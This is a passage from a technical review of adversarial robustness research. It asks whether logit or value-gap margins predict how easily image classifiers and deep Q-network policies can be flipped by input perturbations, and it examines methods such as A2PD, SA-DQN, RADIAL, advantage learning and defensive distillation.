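Four states make six pairs. Five are in the right order and one (X and Y) is not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order.

Tau depends only on order, so multiplying every logit by ten leaves it unchanged. This removes the problem of temperature as long as all the states come from one policy.

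### Margin consistency in image classifiers

The closest full study is about images. Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the smaller logit margin also has the smaller input margin. They prove that a classifier has this property exactly when, for every perturbation budget, some cut-off on the logit margin separates the fragile images, which an attacker can flip, from the rest. In the example, a budget of 3 can flip W and Y but not X, and no cut-off can put Y below it and X above it. Cut-offs do exist for budgets of 2 and 5, because a misordered pair matters only when the budget falls between its two input margins.

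The experiments covered 32 networks, 19 trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 13 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Most came from RobustBench, a public collection, and all had been trained to resist attacks. Ordinary networks were left out because attacks on them succeed on practically every image, which leaves almost no robust images to distinguish from fragile ones.

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margins with FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest point where the predicted class changes. They ran it on all 10,000 test images, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. To check the estimates, they calculated the percentage of images that each network classified correctly and that had an estimated margin above 8/255. They compared this with the network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The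 two percentages differed by an average of 1.3 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 points for CIFAR-100.

They also tried networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and a few trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs:

| Networks | Number | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, the two exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
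| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

These are strong correlations. Even at 0.63, the logit margin puts about four pairs in five in the right order.

The logit margin was also good at flagging fragile images, meaning those that an attack can flip within 8/255. In the 30 CIFAR networks with strong ℓ∞ correlations, a random fragile image had a smaller logit margin than a random robust one 93% to 98% of the time. But a cut-off high enough to catch 95% of the fragile images also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones. The margin is therefore accurate enough for choosing which inputs to check with a slower method, but not for certifying robustness.

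The cut-offs varied widely between networks, so the scale problem from the first section also occurs in real networks. On CIFAR-10, catching 95% of the fragile images took a cut-off of 1.20 in one network and 11.04 in another, at the same budget. A logit margin of 5 would therefore be classed as safe in the first network and fragile in the second.

A strong correlation also does not mean that a network is robust. One CIFAR-100 network had a tau of 0.83 but classified only 19% of images correctly under attack. One of the two exceptions, which the study labels XU80, had a tau of only 0.43 but kept 64% accuracy under attack, among the highest on CIFAR-10.

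The other exception, DI0, had a tau of 0.28. For both DI0 and XU80, the cut-off that caught 95% of fragile images also flagged more than 80% of the robust ones, which makes the logit margin almost useless for telling them apart. Both networks came from training methods that enlarge input margins directly. The method probably doesn't fully explain DI0's low tau, because a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, apparently with the same method, reached 0.66. The last-layer correction described earlier barely helped, raising tau to 0.32 for DI0 and 0.45 for XU80.

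To fix this, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the input margin from the classifier's last hidden layer. They used 5,000 training images whose input margins they had estimated with attacks, holding back 1,000 for validation. Tau rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.62 for XU80, and false alarms fell to 51% and 33% respectively. The hidden layer therefore contained a good deal of information about the distance to the boundary that the logit margin did not reflect. The method requires thousands of attacks up front, but each new input then needs only a forward pass.

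Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the logit margin tracks the input margin because the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances near the boundary, up to a constant factor. A limit on how fast the logits change wouldn't be enough, they point out, because an image far from the boundary could still have a small logit margin. In terms of the CLEVER-Q theorem, preserving distances would mean that sensitivity is about the same for every image, so dividing the logit margin by it would hardly change how the images rank. Their measurements fit this explanation. The input margin correlated with how far the hidden representation moved on the way to the boundary, and that distance correlated with the logit margin.

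### Later work on classifiers

There appears to be no published replication of these correlations, but later papers add related results. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that if a change to an image flips its label, the clean logit margin was at most √2 times the ℓ2 length of the resulting change in the logits. For example, a logit change of length 1 cannot flip a label whose margin is 2. The bound uses the logit change that occurred, so it needs no estimate of sensitivity, but it can't predict the effect of an untried perturbation. It can help diagnose observed flips. If they happen only at tiny margins, the margin is the weak point, whereas flips at wide margins mean the logits must have moved a long way.

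*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) also relates the guaranteed radius to the margin divided by a local sensitivity. In training, it uses a stand-in that is easier to compute, the average change in the softmax probabilities under random perturbations. This average can miss the one direction an attacker would choose.

A further difficulty is that a deployed system under attack receives only the altered input, never the clean one. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) starts from this problem. If the difference between any two scores changes by at most L per unit of perturbation, and an attacker with budget ε makes a new class win, that class can lead by at most Lε, because it was behind on the clean input. A margin above Lε on the received input therefore rules out a flip within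 that budget. The same argument would hold for a policy, given a trustworthy L.

*RAT* (2025) found that misclassified images have smaller input margins than correctly classified ones, meaning they lie closer to the classifier's decision boundary. On many benchmarks, this distance identified errors better than other common confidence measures did.

### What carries over to policies

Much of the method carries over from image classification. Zhang and colleagues note that keeping a DQN's greedy action fixed resembles robust classification, with the greedy action as the correct label. The ranking test doesn't need correct labels, since both margins concern whatever the network chose, right or wrong. The search for the nearest boundary also carries over. Korkmaz (2022) applied minimum-distance attacks from image classification to Atari policies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn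 Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*.

If an attack changes a classifier's label for a cat from "cat" to "dog", the classifier is now wrong. Korkmaz points out that actions have no such ground truth and that there is no reason to assume in advance that a change of action is bad. Korkmaz therefore defines a policy's sensitive directions by how much they reduce reward. A high tau for a policy would show that wide margins go with stable actions, but not whether those actions were worth keeping.

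Near-ties make this worse. A game state often has several actions that are about equally good, whereas an image usually has one right class. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) models each learned value as the true value plus noise, so when the gap is small, the noise can determine which action ranks highest. If the values of Pong's two upward moves are nearly equal, a tiny perturbation may swap their order, and the test will count the state as fragile even though the paddle moves the same way. With enough such states, tau could be high mainly because small margins predict harmless swaps.

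Classifiers and Q-networks also have different training goals. Classifier training typically pushes the right class's score above the others on every image, whereas a Q-network has to match actual values. When the ball is far away, the true values of up and down are close. The value gap then reflects how much the choice of action matters, so there is less reason to expect it to follow distance to the boundary.

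Finally, states from the same episode are not independent, unlike test images. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and Wu and colleagues found that the certified radius in Pong rose and fell periodically for every training method they tried. A thousand frames from ten rallies may therefore provide little more information than ten independent observations. Vulnerabilities also recur across states. Korkmaz computed a perturbation direction in one state and added it to the observations throughout another episode, and in several cases it pushed the policy towards the same action in different states. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the inputs on which an agent fails cluster in certain regions, so a sample that misses those regions would make the policy look safer than it is.

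### The CartPole figures

The closest reinforcement-learning measurements are in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*. It compares an ordinary DQN with CIQ, a network that learns during training which observations have been disturbed. After training, CIQ predicts whether the current observation is disturbed and switches between two sub-networks accordingly. The DQN and CIQ each had 9.7 million parameters.

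The table shows how often each agent kept its action when Gaussian noise or a one-step gradient attack altered the observation, as a share of steps. It also shows each agent's average CLEVER-Q score on clean states.

| Interference | Steps affected | DQN: same action | DQN: score | CIQ: same action | CIQ: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10% | 82.10% | 0.176 | 99.61% | 0.221 |
| Gaussian | 20% | 72.15% | 0.130 | 98.52% | 0.235 |
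| Gaussian | 30% | 69.74% | 0.109 | 98.12% | 0.232 |
| Adversarial | 10% | 62.23% | 0.169 | 99.52% | 0.248 |
| Adversarial | 20% | 9.68% | 0.171 | 98.52% | 0.236 |
| Adversarial | 30% | 1.22% | 0.052 | 98.10% | 0.230 |

CIQ has a higher score than the DQN in every row and also keeps its action more often, as expected if the score predicts robustness. The DQN's own rows support this less well. When adversarial interference rose from 10% to 20% of steps, the DQN's rate of unchanged actions fell from 62.23% to 9.68%, but its score stayed at about 0.17. The score dropped only in the next row, where the agent kept almost none of its actions.

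The 9.68% is odd in itself and needs an explanation before anyone relies on it much. If only a fifth of the observations are disturbed, an agent that reacts to the current one alone must keep its action at least 80% of the time. An agent that receives a stack of recent observations can keep its action less often, because one disturbed observation stays in its input for several decisions. But the rate would fall below 10% only if the stack held at least 11 observations and nearly every affected decision changed.

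Even if the table's numbers are accurate, they don't show whether the gap matters. The DQN trained under the same kind of interference it faced in testing, so each row describes differently trained networks. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* points out that separately trained Q-functions also lead agents to different states, so a direct comparison mixes several effects. The rate of interference also changes from row to row, and more interference means more chances to flip an action, whatever the margins are. CIQ may be stable because it detects the interference and switches sub-networks.

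CLEVER-Q divides the value gap by an estimate of how sensitive the values are to the input. CIQ could therefore have smaller gaps than the DQN and still score higher if its values changed more slowly with the input. Because the table gives only this ratio, averaged over states, it can't show what the gap predicts by itself.

A second set of figures comes from CIQ agents all trained with 30% interference. When tested at 10% interference, they had a score of 0.239 and kept 98.5% of their actions. At 50%, the score was 0.215 and they kept 92.4%. Both numbers fell, but the extra interference alone could explain why the agents kept fewer actions.

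### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare a policy's probability margin or logit margin with attack success state by state. In the closest work, the radius is related to the gap by construction. Wu and colleagues compute their radius from the smoothed gap, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) links a certified radius to the gap between the top two Q-values. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, build a policy network whose scores can't change faster than its input under the ℓ∞ norm. Its input margin is then at least half its action margin in every state, so ranking states by action margin is the same as ranking them by guaranteed radius. They report rewards and certification rates, but not whether the distances found by attacks follow that order. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement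 Learning* (2019) relates the spread of Q-values in a state to how much an attack there would reduce the return, not to whether the action changes.

The experiment would start with a single frozen policy and sample 25 well-spaced states from each of 200 episodes, giving 5,000 states. Because a DQN is deterministic, the episodes need random starts or they may repeat one another. In each state, a program would record the logit margin or value gap, the probability margin, the entropy and an estimate of sensitivity. It would then run a minimum-distance attack towards each competing action, using several starting points, and keep the shortest perturbation that changes the policy's choice. If every attempt fails, the program should record "no flip found up to this distance", because leaving such states out would remove the most robust ones.

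Attacks give only upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes an action, so the experiment should begin where those bounds can be checked. CartPole has four inputs, so a grid with 50 values for each has 6.25 million points, which is few enough to search around a sample of states. On Atari, certified radii would give a lower bound to compare with the attack's upper bound.

The main result would be tau between each margin and the input margin, computed separately for each policy and norm because pooling policies would bring back the scale problem. Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole episodes instead of single states. Tau should also be computed within each greedy action and each phase of play, because a high overall value might only mean that both margins are wide when the ball is moving away. A second run would merge actions with the same effect, such as the two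 upward moves in Pong, and count only flips between the merged groups. The test also needs a separate sample of states from attacked episodes, because an attacked agent drifts into situations it seldom meets in normal play. Ngnawé and colleagues left the equivalent question for images, whether the correlation holds on a different kind of input, to future research.

The policies should include both ordinary ones and ones trained to resist attacks. The image results cover only models with such training, while the DQNs that lose every point in Pong to a change of one brightness step were trained without it. Comparing tau for the gap alone with tau for the gap divided by sensitivity would also be useful. If only the ratio ranks the states well, sensitivity varies too much between states for the gap alone to rank them reliably. None of this needs much hardware, since Ngnawé and colleagues estimated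 distances on one Titan Xp, a graphics card from 2017, for classifiers that are mostly far larger than a standard Atari network.

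## Experiments that train policies to have larger gaps

A correlation within one frozen policy can't show that a wide gap causes robustness, because something else, such as the phase of play, may widen both the gap and the input margin. Researchers can get better evidence by changing the training so that the gaps widen, then comparing the new policy with a control that differs in nothing else. If the new policy is harder to attack, the change in training caused the added robustness.

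If a policy trained to have larger gaps is more robust, the gaps may still not be the cause. The same weights determine a network's gaps, its sensitivity and its choice of actions, so no training method can widen the gaps without changing anything else. A new loss may also make the scores change more slowly with the input, scale up all the scores, or lead the agent to a simpler strategy. An experiment isolates the effect of the gap only if it holds these things fixed or measures them separately. Even then, a positive result would apply to whole policies, and wouldn't show that, within one policy, the action is hardest to change in the states with the widest gaps.

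The experiments below that involve attackers date from 2020 and 2021, when robust training for deep reinforcement learning was new. Their scores are now out of date, but their designs still show how hard it is to change the gap without changing anything else.

### A student network with a wide gap

Many defences at the time attacked the agent during training, which is slow and may prepare the agent for only one kind of attack. In *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020) tried to get the same protection without an attacker, by widening the gap. Their method, A2PD, is a form of policy distillation, in which a teacher network learns the game and a student network learns to copy its choices. The teacher was a Rainbow agent, an improved kind of DQN. For each game, they recorded 100,000 of its decisions and trained the student on 90,000 of them.

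Let G(s) be the student's probability for the teacher's action minus its highest probability for any other action. When student and teacher agree, this is the student's probability margin. The "prescription gap" of Qu and colleagues is the smallest value G can take under any perturbation within the budget. If it is above 0, the teacher's action remains the student's most probable action under every allowed perturbation.

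To avoid searching for that perturbation, they replace G near s with a straight line:

G(s + δ) ≈ G(s) + δ · ∇G(s)

where ∇G(s) lists how fast G changes with each input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can lower the last term to −ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. If the clean gap is 0.5, the slopes add up to 60 and the budget is 1/255, the predicted worst-case gap is 0.5 − 60/255, or about 0.26. By this formula, a student is robust if its clean gap is large and its gradient is small, and neither takes an attack to compute.

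The loss has a part for each:

L = −p^η × H

total loss = L + β × ‖∇L‖

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's action, and H is the entropy of the other actions' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the observation. The constants η and β are listed as 1/3 and 0.1.

Lowering L raises p and also spreads the remaining probability evenly, so that no single competitor comes close. Suppose the student gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.6 in a game with six actions. If the remaining 0.4 all goes to one competitor, the gap is 0.2. If the five competitors share it equally, each gets 0.08 and the gap is 0.52. In general, the largest possible gap for a top probability C and n actions is

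C − (1 − C)/(n − 1)

This part of the theory is sound, although the loss only works with three or more actions. With two, there is only one competitor, so the entropy over competitors and the loss are both 0 whatever the student does.

The step from a wide clean gap to robustness is weaker, though Qu and colleagues present it as a guarantee. The straight-line formula leaves out the curvature of G. They assume in one place that the missing terms are equal for the two actions and cancel, and in another that they are small enough to ignore. Neither assumption has to hold for a deep network. Suppose the observation is a single number x, currently 0, and G is 0.5 − 60x². The slope at 0 is 0, so the formula predicts that the gap stays at 0.5 under any perturbation. But at x = 0.1 the gap is −0.1, so the action has changed.

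The loss also depends on the scale of the logits. For example, three actions with logits of 1, 0 and 0 have a top probability of 0.58 and a gap of 0.36. Multiplying the network's logits by ten raises the gap to 0.9999 and saturates the softmax, which shrinks ‖∇L‖ to about 1/390 of its former size. Both parts of the loss improve, but every input margin stays the same. A student can therefore lower its loss partly by becoming more confident, without becoming any harder to attack.

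The scores under attack were nevertheless very good:

| Game | Plain DQN, no attack | Plain DQN, 1/255 | A2PD, no attack | A2PD, 1/255 | A2PD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,308.4 | 56.4 | 1,617.4 | 1,620.8 | 1,606.2 |
| Boxing | 70.9 | 4.8 | 74.2 | 81.9 | 77.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 17.1 |
| Road Runner | 45,534 | 0 | 29,252 | 32,076 | 30,622 |

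The attacks at 1/255 used 10 search steps, and those at 3/255 used 50. On Freeway, the student scored 34.0 under attack, against 0 for the plain DQN. On Road Runner, it also withstood the attacks, but it scored over a third less than the plain DQN did without an attack. These results don't show whether the attacks were strong enough to test such a student.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Bank Heist experiment and reported that the plain DQN scored 56.4 under attack, which is 4% of its score without an attack. Qu and colleagues copied the figure as 564.0, which would be 43%.

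They attribute the students' robustness to the wide gap, and they checked that the students' probability margins were far larger than the teachers' in all five games. But a Rainbow teacher learns values, which can be converted to probabilities only after choosing a temperature, so the difference in margins reflects scale as well as the gap.

A more basic problem is that the experiment lacked a control. The plain DQN differed from the student in its layers, its training and its input, since the student received four frames at a time and the DQN one. Such differences can greatly affect robustness. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, an ordinary A3C agent scored 34,420 on Road Runner without an attack and 31,040 under a 10-step attack at 1/255, while a plain DQN fell to 0 under the same attack. One suggested reason is that the A3C network had max-pooling layers,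 which pass on only the largest value in each small patch and so absorb many small changes. A fair control for A2PD would have been a student trained on the same recorded decisions with an ordinary distillation loss, but Qu and colleagues report no such student.

They also never trained a student with the gap term alone. The six weights they tried for the gradient penalty ranged from 0.001 to 100. On Bank Heist, the rewards were stable at every weight up to 1. On Road Runner, only the student with a weight of 0.01 held up consistently against all the attacks. The failure of the student with a weight of 0.001 is weak evidence that a wide gap is not enough there, because even that small a penalty can matter if the gradients are large. They varied η as well, but looked only at how training converged.

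Training four students per game would separate the effects of the gap term and the gradient penalty. One student would have an ordinary distillation loss, one the gap term, one the gradient penalty and one both. If the student with only the gap term had larger input margins than the ordinary one, the gap term would be at least partly responsible. Comparing input margins rather than probability margins would avoid counting a mere change of scale as an improvement. Researchers would still have to measure both students' sensitivity, because the gap term might change that too.

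Training with A2PD took an average of 18.4 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 41.1 seconds for training against 10-step attacks.

### A fixed margin or a share of the gap

Zhang and colleagues train DQNs on the worst case directly, with a method called SA-DQN. Let W(s) be the smallest lead that the greedy action has over any competitor, anywhere within the budget. To the ordinary Q-learning loss they add, for each state, a multiple of

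max(−W(s), −M)

where M is a fixed positive number. This term falls as the worst-case lead grows and stops falling once the lead reaches M. Training therefore pushes every lead up to M but has no reason to push it further.

Computing W(s) exactly is too hard for networks of this size, so two versions of SA-DQN approximate it. One searches for the worst perturbation with a multi-step attack, and the other computes a guaranteed lower bound on the lead. Under attack on Road Runner, the search version scored 20,402 and the bound version scored 44,732. On Freeway, the scores were 23.7 and 30.0. Both versions push the leads towards a fixed margin, so the margin alone can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is that a search can miss the worst perturbation, and the loss then treats a lead as safe when it isn't.

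RADIAL, the training method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, replaces the fixed margin with a fraction of the network's existing gap between action values. A fixed margin would require the same gap even when two actions are almost equally good.

Suppose two actions have true values of 2.0 and 1.9. According to the RADIAL paper, M is 1 in SA-DQN. Even if perturbations had no effect on the network, the gap would be only 0.1, so the extra term would push the values apart until they differed by 1, for example at 2.45 and 1.45. The Q-learning loss pulls them back towards the true values, so the learned gap ends up between 0.1 and 1.

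Zhang and colleagues clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so a margin of 1 equals one full reward, such as a point in Pong. That is large for these agents, because most single moves in Pong don't decide a point.

RADIAL's loss works as follows. Let a be the action that the agent took and b an action with a lower value, and let D be the gap between them, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). For each such b, the penalty is

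D × max(0, U_b − L_a + cD)

U_b is an upper bound on the value of b within the budget, L_a is a lower bound on the value of a, and c is 0.5 by default. The penalty is 0 when L_a exceeds U_b by at least cD. With the default c, a perturbation can then reduce the gap by at most half.

For the values 2.0 and 1.9, the worst-case lead has to be 0.05. The network can reach this by becoming less sensitive to its input, without changing either value. Because the penalty is multiplied by D, an overlap between nearly equal actions adds little to it. Training treats D as a constant during each update, so shrinking D does not directly reduce the penalty.

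The condition for a zero penalty doesn't depend on scale, because the bounds and the required lead grow along with the Q-values. RADIAL therefore trains the ratio of gap to sensitivity, the same ratio that appears in the CLEVER-Q theorem. Its success is evidence that this ratio predicts robustness, more than evidence that the gap alone does.

The comparison between RADIAL and SA-DQN is fairer than the one between A2PD and a plain DQN, because RADIAL started from the plain DQNs that Zhang and colleagues had released and kept the same architecture. Both methods trained against perturbations of up to 1/255, and at that budget both lost little or nothing in any of the four games. At 5/255, RADIAL still scored 21.0 on Pong, while SA-DQN fell to −19.75. On Road Runner, RADIAL scored 23,820 and SA-DQN scored 3,350. On Bank Heist and Freeway, RADIAL's lead was about 5%.

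Besides the margin, RADIAL differed from SA-DQN in training for more steps and using looser bounds that require less computation. The RADIAL paper also reports a smaller test in which both methods used these looser bounds. On Bank Heist, RADIAL scored 1,349.5 with or without a 1/255 attack, while SA-DQN scored 0 in both cases. On Pong, both scored 21 at 1/255, but at 5/255 RADIAL stayed at 21 and SA-DQN dropped to −20.65. Loose bounds underestimate the worst-case lead, so a fixed margin probably forces the Q-values even further apart.

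How large a share of the gap should survive an attack? The developers trained agents for Road Runner with three values of c:

| Share c | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20,385 | 15,135 | 10,795 | 11,220 |
| 0.5 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| 0.75 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

The agent with c at 0.75 got exactly the same score at every budget, so it was perfectly robust as measured by score lost under attack, but it was nearly useless. The developers think the requirement was so strict that the agent learned some simple policy. An agent that always does the same thing is easy to keep stable because its actions hardly depend on what it observes. On Bank Heist, the agent with c at 0.75 also got the same score at every budget, 896, compared with 1,349.5 for the default without an attack.

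The result for the agent with c at 0.25 is harder to explain. A weaker requirement should interfere less with ordinary play, yet this agent scored less than half as much as the default even without an attacker. On Bank Heist, the two scored almost the same without an attacker. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain the low score, but the table doesn't measure them. At 5/255, the agents with c at 0.25 and 0.5 kept almost the same share of their clean scores, 55% and 54%, although at 1/255 the shares were 74% and 99.9%. Setting c to 0, which requires no margin, didn't give the robustness that the developers wanted. These results support requiring some margin, but they don't show that a larger one is better.

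Later defences also don't provide a comparison in which only the gap changes. These include the sensitivity-limited network of Nie and colleagues (2023), *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) and the worst-case rule of Venkatesh and colleagues (2026).

### What robust training does to the other Q-values

Pushing the top action's Q-value away from the others may also make the other Q-values less accurate. The RADIAL paper compared each Q-value predicted during one episode of Freeway with the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect. SA-DQN's predictions were consistently too high, and its errors were larger than RADIAL's.

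In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, Korkmaz tested lower-ranked actions by forcing agents to take their second-ranked action in a chosen share of states, rather than by altering their observations. If that action is almost as good as the best one, the score should drop only a little. Korkmaz tested both SA-DQN agents and agents with ordinary training, averaged the results over ten episodes, and measured the drop as a fraction of the difference between the clean score and the lowest possible score.

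The SA-DQN agents lost more performance than the ordinary agents when forced to take their second-choice action. On Bank Heist, the ordinary agent's performance drop never exceeded 0.55, even when it had to take its second choice in a large share of states. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives better value estimates for the actions an agent doesn't choose. The proposed explanation is that robust training prioritizes keeping the top action ranked first over estimating the values accurately.

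This test is indirect because it doesn't compare Q-values with the returns that follow the actions. The SA-DQN agents may be worse at recovering from a bad move. Their wide gaps may even be correct, since a wide gap predicts a large loss from taking the second-ranked action, and the loss was large. A direct test would restart the game many times from the same state, take the second-ranked action, let the agent play on, and compare the average return with that action's Q-value.

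If Korkmaz is right, a measured gap can still help to predict flips, because a flip happens when the network's own scores change order, whether or not they are accurate. But the gap can't be trusted to predict how much return a flip loses. If the true values are 2.0 and 1.9 but robust training has moved the estimates to 2.4 and 1.5, the measured gap is 0.9, while the wrong action lowers the expected return by only 0.1.

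A fixed margin could also make the gap worse at ranking states by how easy they are to attack. Suppose the true gaps in two states are 0.02 and 0.8, and training pushes both to about 1. The measured gaps are then almost equal, even if one state is still easier to attack. Something similar may have happened in the image classifiers DI0 and XU80, whose logit margins poorly predicted the input margins that their training had enlarged. Training on a gap, or on something close to it, may therefore make a policy more robust while making the gap less informative.

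### Learning rules that multiply the gap

Bellemare and colleagues studied learning rules that widen the value gap. Their aim was to help agents choose well despite errors in their learned values, not to defend against attackers. One of the rules is advantage learning, which they adapted from Leemon Baird's 1999 work.

In ordinary Q-learning, the target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Call this target T(s, a), and let V(s) be the highest Q-value in the current state. Advantage learning changes the target to

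T(s, a) − α × [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

where α is at least 0 and less than 1. For the greedy action, the bracket is 0 and nothing changes. For every other action, the rule subtracts a share of that action's current gap, and the subtraction is repeated at each update.

The gap doesn't grow forever. Let g* be the true gap between the best action and some other action, and let g be the gap after the values have settled. Each update adds αg to the true gap, so g = g* + αg, which gives

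g = g*/(1 − α)

Setting α to 0.9 makes every gap ten times as large. Bellemare and colleagues prove that if the agent can store its values exactly, the value of the best action stays correct and every inferior action remains inferior.

They trained DQN agents with this rule on 60 Atari games, with ten runs per game. The new agents did significantly better than the ordinary DQN on 37 games and worse on one. The median improvement was 8.4% and the average 27%. In an episode of Space Invaders, the gaps were much wider than the DQN's, as intended, and the estimated values were lower and more realistic. Here, wider gaps coincided with more accurate values for the best action, unlike in SA-DQN.

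There is good reason to doubt that the rule protects against an attacker. If the network stored the settled values exactly, the difference between any two actions' values would be ten times as large in every state, and those differences would change ten times as fast from one state to another. The ratio of gap to sensitivity would therefore stay the same, and so would the greedy action in every state. For a softmax policy, this is the same as dividing the temperature by ten.

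Real networks only approximate values, and a perturbed frame is usually not a screen the game could show. Some of the sensitivity an attacker exploits may therefore come from network errors that don't grow with the gaps. If the gaps grew tenfold while those errors stayed the same size, the attacker would need a larger perturbation. We can't tell from the theory how much of a network's sensitivity comes from such errors.

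Even for its original purpose, a wider gap isn't always better. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, point out that the greedy action is often wrong early in training. The rule then lowers the value of the action that is truly best, and the agent takes longer to discover it. Their clipped version leaves the ordinary target alone when an action is already far behind. It applies the subtraction only if

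[Q(s, a) − Q_low] / [V(s) − Q_low] ≥ c

where Q_low is a lower bound on the values and c is a threshold between 0 and 1, unrelated to RADIAL's.

They illustrate the trade-off with a chain of 11 states in which the agent can move left or right. The largest reward is at the left end, but smaller rewards on the right make moving right look better at first:

| Learning rule | Updates until the policy is optimal | Average gap |
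|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 1.65 |
| Advantage learning | 138 | 163.33 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 113 | 15.71 |

On six small video games, advantage learning improved on the DQN's score by an average of 20%, and clipped advantage learning improved on it by 46%. Zhang, Gan and Tan measured the action gaps in two of those games. In both, the clipped version had smaller gaps than full advantage learning and a higher average score.

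The word "robust" in their title refers to errors in the value estimates. Neither they nor Bellemare and colleagues report any attacks on their agents, and published tests by others are hard to find. Researchers could run such a test with little new equipment. They could train the same network with α at 0 and at 0.9, collect one shared set of game states, and search for the smallest perturbation that flips each agent's action. If the gaps were ten times as wide but the input margins were about the same, the wider gaps would mostly reflect a change in scale. If the input margins grew as well, researchers could then check whether sensitivity had grown less than the gap.

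## Whether a failed attack shows that the gap protects the policy

Most of these experiments judge robustness by whether an attack fails. An attack can fail because no perturbation within the budget changes the action, or because the search missed one that does. A very large probability margin makes such misses more likely because it can erase the gradient that the search follows, without changing any input margin.

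Misses of this kind would bias a margin study towards a positive result. If the search fails mainly in states with very wide margins, those states will look robust, and wide margins will appear to predict robustness even if they are unrelated to the distance to the nearest flip.

### How the gradient vanishes

To attack a softmax policy, a program usually changes the observation so as to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the greedy action's probability:

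L = −ln p₁ = −z₁ + ln [sum of exp(z(b)) over all actions b]

If a logit z(a) rises by a small amount, the second term rises by p(a) times that amount. The first term depends only on z₁ and falls by as much as z₁ rises. The gradient on the logits is therefore p₁ − 1 for the greedy action and p(b) for every other action b.

For the earlier Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0 at temperature 1, the gradient is (−0.43, 0.35, 0.08). An attack that follows it lowers the greedy action's score and raises the others. To find how to change each pixel, the attack multiplies each of these numbers by the slope of the corresponding score with respect to that pixel and adds the products.

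At a temperature of 0.004, the same Q-values give logits of 500, 375 and 0. The runner-up's probability is e⁻¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a 0. The stored probabilities are (1, 0, 0), exactly equal to the target, so all three parts of the gradient are 0. This makes the gradient for every pixel 0, so the attack's steps don't change the image, even though every input margin is the same as at temperature 1.

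Well before this point, once the logit margin passes about 17, p₁ rounds to exactly 1, and the attack's gradient loses the term that lowers the greedy action's score, keeping only the terms that raise the others. The rest of the gradient disappears at a logit margin between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware handles very small numbers.

The remedy is to attack the raw scores, using the runner-up's score minus the greedy action's score as the loss. The program then never computes a probability that could round to 0. The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is −1 for the greedy action, 1 for the runner-up and 0 for the third action, however large the margin is. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.004 multiplies this gradient by 250 but doesn't change its direction.

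Even with this loss, the search should run once for each competing action, because a lower-ranked action may be easier to reach than the runner-up. If the network's hidden layers are flat around an observation, the slopes of the scores are 0 and no choice of loss will help.

### Defensive distillation

An attack can fail because its gradients are missing or misleading, which researchers call gradient masking. The best-known case in image classification is defensive distillation, a defence Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. It trains a network with its softmax at a high temperature, such as 100, and then trains a second network of the same size on the first one's probabilities, at the same temperature. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains that returning the temperature to 1 for actual use makes the second network more confident.

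During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. After training, the temperature is set to 1 and the logits are no longer scaled down. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports the sum of the logits' absolute values in networks that recognize handwritten digits. The sum averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

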